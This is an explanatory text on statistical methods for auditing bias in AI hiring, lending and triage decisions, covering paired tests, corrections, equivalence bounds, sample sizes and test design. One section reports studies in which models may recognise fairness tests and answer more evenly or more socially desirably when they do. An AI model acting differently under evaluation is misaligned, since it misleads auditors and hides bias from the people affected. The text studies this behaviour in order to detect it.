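McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the matched pairs in which the decision changed. As before, *b* pairs get a "yes" only in the first group's version and *c* only in the second's. If identity makes no difference, random variation favours either version equally often, so each changed pair is like the toss of a fair coin. Out of *b* + *c* tosses, we expect (*b* + *c*)/2 to favour the first group, with a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*)/2. The number of standard deviations between *b* and its expected value is

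*z* = (*b* − (*b* + *c*)/2) / (√(*b* + *c*)/2) = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). With no group effect, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

In the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo approved only the White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black name in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's statistic is 510²/1,396, or about 186, far larger than chance would plausibly produce. If the 1,396 pairs in which the decision flipped had split evenly between the two names, the flip rate would still have been 5.8%, but the statistic would have been zero.

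Small audits are much less conclusive. The letting company's Model 2 favoured Party A in nine changed pairs and Party B in three, a gap of six points. The statistic is only 36/12 = 3, and 12 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The test also misses biases that cancel out. To find those, an auditor would have to test each type of property separately or run every version of a file many times.

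### Why unsigned measures mislead

Many audits report the average absolute difference between two groups' scores, which random variation alone makes positive. If scores vary between runs according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average absolute difference between two runs is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. If σ is 2 points on a 100-point scale, an auditor would measure an apparent bias of about 2.3 points in a model that ignored identity.

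With more than two groups, auditors often report the range, the highest score minus the lowest. Six scores have more chances than two to include an unusually high or low one, so the expected range with no bias is 2.53σ, or 5.1 points in this example, which is 2.25 times the expected difference for a pair. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report overlooking this in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark of hiring, lending and triage decisions. They had divided the range over six groups of names by the difference between two identical runs, got about 2.4, and treated that as a substantial disparity, although a ratio of about 2.25 is expected with no bias.

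Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem if an audit counts the cases in which any two groups got different answers. The table shows both effects for a model with no bias and extends the formulas to twenty groups.

| Groups compared | Expected range with a noise of 2 points | Multiple of the two-group figure | Cases without a unanimous decision, if each version has a 10% chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
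| 2 | 2.3 points | 1.00 | 18% |
| 6 | 5.1 points | 2.25 | 47% |
| 10 | 6.2 points | 2.73 | 65% |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 3.31 | 88% |

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, one of the few audits that cover religion, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models assign a priority to emergency calls, with or without a mention of Islamic dress or a Muslim name. They report larger effects for religious appearance than for gender or race. But they ranked the three by average absolute difference, so opposite effects add up instead of cancelling, and leftover noise counts as bias. The comparisons also differ in kind, because the researchers compared the religious cue with no cue but compared a man with a woman. The signed differences for each call, which they also calculated, are better evidence of whether models treat Muslims as more dangerous.

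### Correcting the range

Morla and colleagues correct the comparison by measuring the range of scores across six groups against the range that noise alone would produce across six values. They submit each profile repeatedly under the same name to see how much its score varies. They then draw six random values, scaled to that profile's variation, and take their range. The average range over many draws and profiles is what to expect from a model that ignores names. If there is no bias, the observed range divided by this expected range should be about 1. The ratio was above 1 for 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt before the correction, and for ten after it. The researchers attribute those ten to models that gave nearly the same score each time, which left almost no noise to divide by.

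Auditors also use a randomization test. If names make no difference, the six scores for a profile could have been attached to the six names in any order. A computer shuffles the names within each profile thousands of times and recalculates a chosen statistic after every shuffle. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no group effect. It is roughly the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real result. The test doesn't assume that the noise is normally distributed.

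Morla and colleagues average each group's scores across all profiles and use the range of those averages as the test statistic. A group that often comes last has a low average, and shuffling spreads its low scores among the other groups, which narrows the range. The range within each profile would not work as the statistic because shuffling never changes it. If a profile's six scores are 70, 71, 72, 72, 73 and 75, the range is 5 whichever name got the 75. The p-value would therefore always be 1, even if the same group came last on every profile.

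The two methods flagged different combinations. Four of the 34 showed a consistent ordering of the groups after correction for multiple tests, but none of these four had an unusually wide range. Their highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points on the 100-point scale. Two other combinations had unusually wide ranges but no consistent ordering, which suggests scatter rather than bias. An auditor looking for a small but regular penalty on a religion or party should rely mainly on the randomization test.

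### Many comparisons

At the usual 5% level, a test will flag a perfectly fair model up to one time in twenty, so an audit that makes hundreds of comparisons will probably flag some differences even if the model is fair. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, so the corrected threshold is 0.36%. At that threshold, two of the nine significant gaps in favour of Black names are no longer significant. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared models' exam answers when the models played people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant backgrounds. Five of the 720 comparisons were significant, and only two remained so after correction.

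The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an audit reports. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *i* is its place in the list, and reports that result and all those before it. Of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study by Young and Matthews, 25 had p-values below 0.05, and none remained significant after this correction.

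The result can depend on which comparisons are included in the correction. When Young and Matthews corrected only within each set of seven comparisons, six differences remained significant, all of them higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. Morla and colleagues found four significant results, but they would have found six under their original plan and three under a stricter method. Auditors should therefore decide which comparisons to include before they see any results.

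Comparisons that share a reference group tend to agree with each other. Young and Matthews compared seven kinds of patient with a White man. If his pain ratings had come out low by chance, all seven others would have appeared to get higher ratings, and counting those results as seven separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

### Using the same case repeatedly

A thousand runs of one loan file give a precise estimate of how the model treats that file, but very little information about other files. The number of different cases therefore usually limits what an audit can show. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs of candidates, so they also averaged the four differences within each posting and treated the 6,006 postings as their sample. Their main conclusions did not change.

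Running each case more times can't make up for having too few cases. Young and Matthews began with six patients. If each patient's average difference counts as one observation, there are only 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign directions to the six differences, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. That can't remain significant after correction for seven comparisons, so they added 50 cases written by a clinician. The police dispatch study by Guey and colleagues has a similar weakness. They ran each version of a call 30 times, but these runs were ten phrasings repeated three times each at temperature zero, and the religion comparison used only five different calls.

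Very large audits can have the same limitation. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points by swapping names in sentences about politicians, countries and companies. They tested judgements about text rather than decisions about people, and found that models judged left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing ones, and Western countries more favourably than the Global South. But the political comparison covers 984 politicians, and testing more sentences about them would not increase that number. The scores are also scaled by how much models' answers vary between names, so a large score can reflect a tiny change in the answer.

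### What a null result rules out

*Digital Gatekeepers* infers from mostly non-significant results that nationality was not a major factor in its simulated immigration decisions. That is a risky inference, because a small or noisy audit can miss a large effect. An *equivalence test* gives a limit instead. The auditor decides in advance on a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, the audit has ruled out a larger gap at the 5% level. (The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% error in each direction.)

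*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends that regulators require an equivalence test, in which a firm has to show that any gap between groups is within the permitted limit. With an ordinary significance test, a firm passes unless the data prove bias, so it benefits from a small audit.

With 150 groups of four candidates, Vohra and Ravikiran could only rule out differences of more than 0.174 rank positions between Black and White names in hiring. With 750 groups, the bound fell to 0.052, inside their margin of 0.067. They disclose that they decided to enlarge the sample after seeing the first result. They could not rule out differences of 0.067 in lending or triage. An audit can also bound differences in one outcome more tightly than in another. In the clinician-written cases, Young and Matthews ruled out differences of more than about a quarter of a point, on a ten-point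 scale, in models' ratings of pain severity. But in their first study, which had six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

If an auditor chooses the margin after seeing the data, the result is only what *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls an exclusion bound. It rules out effects above a certain size without showing that smaller ones are acceptable. For example, the published interval for non-Western citizenship in Chupilkin's loan test implies a 90% interval from about −1.17 to −0.05 points, which rules out an average penalty of more than about 1.2 points out of 100. The bound does not apply to any one model or nationality.

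A bound is only as reliable as the audit that produced it. A *planted disparity* is a known bias that the auditor inserts to check that the audit can detect one of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings. Their audit measured a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the intervals included zero, so the audit could not reliably detect effects as small as the ones in dispute. Morla and colleagues used a simulated model that deducted 25 points from Black women's names. Detecting that deduction shows that the software works, but the deduction is about ten times the size of the differences they found in real models.

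Planting a bias in the results also doesn't test whether the model detected the identity cue. An auditor could check that by instructing the model to penalise one group and rerunning the whole audit.

### How many cases an audit needs

Each matched pair adds +1 to the difference between two groups, −1, or nothing if the decision stays the same. If a share *d* of the pairs change, and the gap is small, the standard error of the estimated gap over *n* pairs is about √(*d*/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, the gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

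*n* = 7.84 *d* / gap².

Suppose a bank wants to detect a gap of two percentage points between Christian and Muslim applicants, and a pilot suggests that the decision will differ within 10% of pairs. The bank needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 pairs, each from a different loan file. Detecting a one-point gap would take four times as many pairs, or 7,840.

The required sample size depends heavily on the estimate of *d*. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, found that sample sizes based on the observed rate of changed answers differed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7 from those given by a formula that ignores the pairing. A handful of pilot cases is too few to estimate *d* reliably. When Bellibatlu and colleagues went from four patients to sixteen, their estimate of the floor fell from 13.6% to 8.7%, and the number of cases needed to expect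 25 changed pairs rose from 184 to 289.

For scores, running each version more than once also helps, because averaging reduces the noise. Morla and colleagues estimate that 36 profiles with three runs each would detect a shift of half the standard deviation of the noise about as reliably as 50 profiles with two runs each. They prefer the first design because the third run gives a better estimate of the noise.

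### An audit of twenty nationalities

A lender wants to know whether a model treats applicants of twenty nationalities alike. It creates twenty versions of each loan file, one per nationality, which allows 20 × 19/2 = 190 comparisons between nationalities. If the model were perfectly fair, testing each comparison at the 5% level would produce up to nine or ten false alarms on average. Auditing five models would require 950 comparisons.

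The auditor can begin with a single randomization test on the range of the twenty average scores or approval rates, which gives one p-value for whether nationality matters at all. To find out which nationalities are affected, the auditor could compare each with the lender's home nationality. This takes 19 tests, instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair of nationalities. With a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, the 7.84 in the sample-size rule becomes about 14.8. If 10% of pairs change, detecting a two-point gap then takes about 3,700 loan files. With 190 tests, it would take about 5,000.

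Testing twenty versions of each of 3,700 files would take 74,000 requests. Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 short requests to a small commercial model. At that price, the test would cost about $150, or $450 with three runs of each version. Writing 3,700 realistic loan files that differ in substance would be much harder than paying for the requests. Using 370 files ten times each would not be a substitute, because the model might treat those 370 unusually.

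Before the audit, the auditor could simulate a few hundred sets of results, each with one nationality's approval rate lowered by two points. The analysis should pick out that nationality in about 80% of them. After the audit, the lender might want to claim that no nationality's approval rate differs from the home rate by more than two points. All 19 intervals would then have to fall within that margin. No further correction is needed, because a single failure blocks the claim, but a fair model has 19 chances to fail by bad luck. A lender that expects to make this claim should therefore plan for more files than the 3,700 needed to detect a gap.

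## How the design of a test changes its result

An audit with thousands of well-chosen loan files can still mislead if the design of the test changes the model's answers. The auditor has to decide whether to show the model one applicant or several, in what order, how much to tell it about the lender, and how obvious to make it that the request is a test. Nearly all the experiments on these choices varied race or gender. What they show about test design probably applies to religion, nationality and politics better than their findings about which group a model favours do.

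### Rating one case or ranking several

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or the cost of education. Lukk wrote the appeals by hand after studying 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns, and used names to suggest each claimant's race and gender. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions below White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 below, though the Hispanic gap could be due to chance. Black claimants ranked about as well as White ones. These effects are tiny, but an auditor who collected only ratings would conclude that the models favour Asian claimants over White ones, when rankings alone would suggest the opposite.

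*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) compared two ways of testing 22 models for gender bias. In the first, the models chose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models saw each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so neither gender had better CVs overall. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they instead scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's scores averaged only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no single model's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

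These two results conflict less than they seem to. If scores followed a normal distribution, an advantage of 0.09 standard deviations would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs. A ten-point scale also hides small differences by rounding, whereas a slight preference may decide a forced choice between two equally good CVs. Paired choices are therefore good at detecting bias, but they can exaggerate how much it would matter to an employer who scores applicants separately.

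The result also depends on whether being chosen brings a benefit or a harm. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank, used only pairs but tested both kinds of outcome. The 20 models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the choice brought a benefit, such as a mortgage, a promotion or asylum, and the man 51.3% of the time, close to parity, when it brought a harm, such as eviction, dismissal or deportation. An audit of deportation decisions alone would have missed most of the gender bias. Although the scenarios included asylum and deportation, Rozado varied gender and ethnicity, not nationality.

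Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 fictional profiles in each field from the benchmark by Morla and colleagues and presented each under 40 different names. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5) rated every profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on each, and ranked profiles in sets of four.

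In a transparent bundle, the same profile appears under four names, one for each race. In a disguised bundle, the four profiles also differ in quality, so the request looks like an ordinary shortlist. The researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. One full rotation takes four bundles, as in this example, where A is the strongest profile and D the weakest.

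| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, A | Black, B | Hispanic, C | Asian, D |
| 2 | Black, C | White, D | Asian, A | Hispanic, B |
| 3 | Hispanic, D | Asian, C | White, B | Black, A |
| 4 | Asian, B | Hispanic, A | Black, D | White, C |

In bundle 4, the Black candidate will probably come last because that profile is the weakest. But over the four bundles, each race has every level of quality once and every position once, so a lasting difference in average rank should come from the names. The study also used placebo bundles, in which all the names suggested the same race and gender, to measure how large a gap would appear by chance between groups that did not differ.

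The reversal did not appear. For Black and White names in hiring, the gap in ratings differed from the gap in rankings by 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). None of the 36 planned comparisons (four groups, three fields and three formats) was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Black names scored 0.047 points higher in the hiring ratings. This difference is in the same direction as Lukk's and about half the size, so a small advantage in ratings remains plausible.

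These null results have limits. In hiring, the equivalence test described earlier rules out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as Lukk's for Asian claimants, but it does not rule one out in lending or triage. The models could also give tied ranks, so the study did not test how a model orders equal candidates when it has to. Twelve profiles per field is a small sample of possible applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their five models, both effects were in the same direction as in the original, but both intervals included zero. The reversal may be specific to charity or to the way Lukk wrote the appeals, or it may be too small for their replication to confirm.

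The format of a test does not always matter. When Tan and colleagues tested models on Singapore résumés, Chinese and Caucasian candidates ranked highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest, both when the models compared candidates directly and when they scored candidates and drew up a shortlist. The main change was at the bottom, where Indian candidates did worst in direct comparisons and Malay women did worst in scoring.

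### List position

In Rozado's hiring experiment, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, so position mattered more than gender. This preference was statistically significant in 21 of the 22 models. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standard deviations, that is about twice the largest race or gender effect they measured in rankings, but the data are too imprecise to be sure that position mattered more.

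Some models favour the first candidate, but *Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 study of hiring screeners by Roy, Majumdar and Deb, found that four open-weight models favoured later ones. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two résumés 58% more often when it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. Among four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last.

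Models' preference for early options may be stronger in longer lists of applicants. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that this preference grew with the number of options in general tasks that did not involve choosing between applicants. The preference persisted when the researchers reversed the numbering, so the models were responding to an option's position rather than its number. Labels can also affect choices. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time.

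Suppose an auditor asks a model to choose between candidates from two parties and always lists Party A's candidate first. A model that ignored politics but chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time would appear to favour Party A by 27 percentage points. Running each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this error.

Averaging the results from both orders cannot recover a preference that position has overridden, though. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose between summaries in both orders. Swapping the order changed which summary the model chose in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and set-up. In an audit of applicants, each such pair would count once for each party and look neutral. If position decided 53% of pairs and the model favoured Party A in 60% of the others, Party A's average selection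 rate would be 0.53 × 50% + 0.47 × 60% = 54.7%. An auditor should therefore also report how many verdicts changed when the order was swapped, and compare that number with the noise floor.

### The realism of the context

Most substitution tests use a short instruction and a file. A real employer's prompt also describes the company and the job, and may limit how many candidates can advance. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested the effect of such details in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the name and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, the strongest of which warned of legal consequences for discrimination in either direction.

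With bare prompts, the four open-weight models favoured one race by no more than about two percentage points. When the researchers added that the job was at Meta and included text about the company's culture from its careers page, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Those three gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short justification before answering, but a gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, the largest gaps were about 12 points, but individual combinations of model, context and instruction reached up to 15.

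The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds does not seem to explain the gaps, since removing it made little difference and a description of the defence contractor Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Editing the models' internal activity reduced the gaps where the written instructions had failed to do so.

Part of the change probably comes from how many candidates the models accepted. The four open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the bare prompts, which left little room for one group to do better than another, and 40% to 83% in the realistic prompts. Mistral Small's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40%. A two-point gap at 87% is a difference of about 0.18 in log-odds, which at 40% would be a gap of about four points. The fall in acceptance would therefore explain a rise from two points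 to four, but not to 11. An overly strict prompt can also hide bias. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the original top-10% rule, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test.

Instructions to be fair have also had mixed results outside hiring. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade texts labelled with the names of different AI models, although one model had written them all. Asking for fair ratings removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An auditor should test the exact prompt a company uses, including any anti-bias wording, because neither that wording nor an unbiased result with a different prompt guarantees fair decisions.

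### Whether the model recognises a test

*Test recognition* is a model's ability to tell that a request is a fairness test. Four identical applications from people of four races look much more like a test than like an employer's normal work. If a model treats groups more evenly when it recognises a test, the audit will underestimate its bias.

In Lukk's test, models had to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the claimants' appeals differed only in names, most models gave everyone the same amount almost every time. When the appeals also described different situations, the typical model split the money equally in only 2% of the sets of appeals that varied race, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

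But equal shares are also the right answer when nothing relevant differs, as Lukk acknowledges, and a model could give that answer without recognising anything. Random variation also inflates the dollar figures, because they are averages of absolute gaps. The disguised bundles contain plenty of this variation and identical shares contain none, so some of the increase may be noise.

Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby test used bundles in which the four candidates had the same profile, race and gender, and differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied the candidates in every one of these bundles, as they did in every transparent bundle on race, but they never tied all the candidates in a disguised bundle. So the ties are not specific to race. Lukk had suspected that they were, because models rarely split the money equally when the appeals gave different reasons for needing it, but those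 reasons, unlike most hobbies, are relevant to the decision.

To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its own earlier request in a new session and asked what the request had been for. The answers depended heavily on how they asked.

| Type of request | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same profile, four races | 100% | 89% |
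| Same profile, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised bundle, four races | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo bundle, one race | 74% | 5% |

The placebo bundles contain no racial comparison, yet in the multiple-choice version the models called 74% of them fairness tests. Offering "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option apparently led the models to select it. Answers to the open question are more believable, and they suggest that the disguise worked, though a model may recognize a fairness test without mentioning it.

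A question that works for one model may fail for another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that prompts chosen for revealing recognition well in one model could do little better than guessing in others. Their measurements also depended on which model had written the ordinary conversations used for comparison.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Lukk cites work by Bufan Gao and Elisa Kreiss, who found that prompts resembling an evaluation drew more socially desirable answers in tests of gender bias. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of a test had a limited effect on what they did. Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether models tied the candidates in the transparent bundles because the applications were identical or because the test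 was recognisable, since both were true every time. Whatever the cause, when a model ties every candidate, the auditor learns nothing about its preferences in a real shortlist, where the candidates differ.

### How large gaps and null results can both be right

Karvonen and Marks found average gaps of up to 12 points, while Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models, whose developers may have reduced the bias. They also used minimal prompts, without any company description or limit on places. Karvonen and Marks found little bias with bare prompts too, so the two studies' results are consistent.

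The identity cues also differed. Karvonen and Marks gave names and pronouns, while Vohra and Ravikiran gave only names. In Rozado's experiment, stating the candidate's gender increased the preference for women from 56.9% to 58.9%, so a stronger cue can produce a larger gap. The samples differed too, with 111 résumés in one study and 12 profiles per field in the other. The 12-point gap is the largest of many averages, one for each combination of model and context, so it probably overstates the typical gap.

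The yes-or-no decisions in Vohra and Ravikiran's test may also have included few of the close calls in which a bias can show. The models shortlisted 56% of hiring profiles, but a rate near half can come from clear-cut decisions. The gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval of −0.5 to 0.2. If the 600 decisions per racial group were independent, the interval would extend more than five points either way. The much narrower published interval suggests that the models gave nearly every profile the same answer under every name.

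Roy, Majumdar and Deb show how extreme this insensitivity can be. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a résumé that met every requirement, then made weaker versions by removing the evidence for one, two or three required qualifications. Each model gave every version 20 yes-or-no verdicts and, in separate requests, 20 scores from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of jobs in which the model shortlisted the weaker résumé less often, or gave it a lower average score.

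| Model | Verdict, one removed | Verdict, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |

Removing two required qualifications did not lower Nemotron's shortlisting rate for any of the 14 jobs. If it also shortlisted Muslims and Christians at equal rates, that would be very weak evidence that it treats them alike, because its decisions hardly depend even on the job's requirements.

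When the researchers varied American first names, Nemotron's scores showed statistically significant differences in 29 comparisons between groups, while the other three models' scores showed none. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An audit that recorded only Nemotron's verdicts, and not its scores, would probably have missed these differences.

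The same study compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. This null result deserves more weight than one based on verdicts alone, because all four models' scores usually fell when qualifications were missing. It still does not put an upper limit on the size of any caste effect.

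Auditors can also use qualifications to interpret the size of a bias. For a backend engineering job, removing the evidence of database skills lowered the candidate's score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS and about 4 with Nemotron. If a party office on the CV lowered the score by two points, that penalty would be about a tenth of the penalty for the missing skill with GPT-OSS and about half with Nemotron.

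### A design that addresses these problems

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its screening model treats Christian, Muslim, Hindu and non-religious candidates alike. The auditor should start with the employer's own prompt, including the job description, the company details and any instruction against bias. The test should also have the same number of places as the employer's real selection process. A second set of runs with a bare prompt would show whether the context changes the result.

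The auditor then collects several hundred résumés, runs each one through the model repeatedly without a religious cue, and keeps mostly those it accepts about 30% to 70% of the time. Each résumé gets four versions that differ in one line, which describes the same volunteer duties at a church, a mosque, a Hindu temple or a secular charity.

The auditor first sends each version to the model in a separate request. This avoids position effects and makes the test harder to spot. In the study by Vohra and Ravikiran, models answering in their own words never described a request with a single profile as a fairness test. The auditor records the verdict and either a score or the probability of "yes". If the employer also ranks candidates, the auditor adds disguised bundles, rotating the four groups through quality levels and list positions as in the table of bundles above. The auditor should report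 results for the two formats separately and give the most weight to the format the employer uses.

To check whether a model recognizes the test, the auditor shows it a mix of test requests and real past applications in new sessions and asks an open question about what each was for. If the model identifies the test requests as fairness tests more often than it does the real applications, the auditor needs to make the test requests more realistic.

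The audit also needs a version of each résumé with one required qualification missing. If the model does not rate that version lower, the auditor should not treat equal results for the four religious groups as evidence of fairness. If it does, the auditor can judge the size of any gap between the groups by comparing it with the drop in rating caused by the missing qualification.

Every group has to appear on the same résumés equally often, including in any side experiment. Vohra and Ravikiran did not do this when they tested whether rewording the instructions mattered. Their schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. One rewording therefore seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black candidates. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the apparent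 effect shrank to 0.01 points.

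## Comparing outcomes between groups in deployed systems

Substitution tests put invented or altered files through a model. Auditors can also use a deployed system's records of decisions about real people to compare how often each group received a favorable decision. In hiring, this comparison covers the applicants an employer actually gets, the employer's own settings, and any neutral rule that happens to exclude one group. Gaps between groups are harder to explain than in substitution tests, because real applicants differ in more than their identity.

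### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend the selection practice by showing that the job requires it.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports these ratios for roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. The researchers, who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, removed names, locations and other personal details from the résumés, then had models score how well each candidate fitted the job. A score at or above the model's median counted as selection. The candidates had declared their own race and gender, but the models never received this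 information. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

| Group | Selection rate | Impact ratio | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 66.2% | 1.00 | No |
| White | 56.9% | 0.86 | No |
| Two or more races | 54.4% | 0.82 | No |
| Black | 53.7% | 0.81 | No |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 52.1% | 0.79 | Yes |
| Hispanic | 46.7% | 0.71 | Yes |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 46.2% | 0.70 | Yes |

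Eight of the nine general-purpose models had a ratio below 0.8 for at least one racial group. The lowest ratio for Eightfold's product was 0.957, though the company has an interest in that result. As with the Texas teaching applicants, masking the names does not show whether the gaps come from bias or from differences in qualifications.

Many ratios are too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 0.8. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.774, with a margin of error of ±0.071, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. Picking the lowest of seven ratios also exaggerates the disparity, as does taking the range over several groups. A ratio of approval rates can make a large difference in rejection rates look small. If a lender approves 95% of citizens and 80% of foreigners, the ratio is 0.84, but foreigners are four times as likely to be turned down.

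### Passing with unequal treatment and failing without it

Suppose two employers each screen 1,000 Christian and 1,000 Muslim applicants. Employer 1 accepts strong and middling Christians but only strong Muslims. Employer 2 accepts strong and middling applicants of both religions.

| | Employer 1, Christians | Employer 1, Muslims | Employer 2, Christians | Employer 2, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
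| Strong | 200 | 450 | 200 | 100 |
| Middling | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Weak | 500 | 250 | 500 | 700 |
| Accepted | 500 | 450 | 500 | 300 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Employer 1 passes the four-fifths rule, although it rejects 300 Muslims it would have accepted if they were Christian. Employer 2 would make the same decision about each applicant regardless of religion, but it fails the rule. A substitution test would therefore detect discrimination only at Employer 1. Employer 2 might still have a legal problem if the criteria that separate its middling applicants from its weak ones have little to do with the job.

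### Adjusting for qualifications

An auditor can compare groups more fairly by looking only at applicants with similar qualifications, or by controlling for qualifications in a regression. Among middling applicants, Employer 1 accepts every Christian and no Muslims, while Employer 2 accepts everyone. These adjustments work only if the auditor's data include the relevant facts the employer used. If Muslims more often lacked a required licence and the data did not record licences, the adjusted gap would look like discrimination.

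Adjustment can also hide the bias the auditor is looking for. Suppose a model scores each résumé for "team fit", deducting two points for volunteering at a mosque, and accepts everyone who scores at least seven. Muslims and Christians with the same score always get the same decision, so an auditor who adjusts for this score will find no gap, even though the model has rejected people for their religion.

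A similar difficulty arises when earlier discrimination has affected people's qualifications. If firms in a trade long refused to promote foreigners, adjusting for seniority shows whether a model treats equally senior people alike, but doesn't account for why few foreigners are senior. Whether to adjust for seniority is partly a judgement about what an employer may fairly consider. An auditor can report the gap between groups with and without the adjustment.

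### The outcome test

In the outcome test, associated with the economist Gary Becker, auditors compare each group's outcomes after the decision, so they do not need to measure qualifications. If a lender holds Muslims to a higher standard than Christians, the Muslims it approves should repay more often than the Christians it approves.

This test can go wrong because it compares average repayment among approved borrowers, while a double standard affects applicants near the cut-off. Suppose a lender approves citizens with at least an 80% chance of repaying, but requires 90% from foreigners. Half the approved citizens have an 82% chance and half have a 98% chance, so 90% of them repay. Half the foreign applicants have an 82% chance and half have a 90% chance. The lender approves only the second half, and 90% of them repay too, so the test misses the discrimination. If the lender used the 80%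 cut-off for everyone, it would approve all the foreign applicants and 86% of them would repay. The test would then wrongly indicate that the lender was favouring foreigners.
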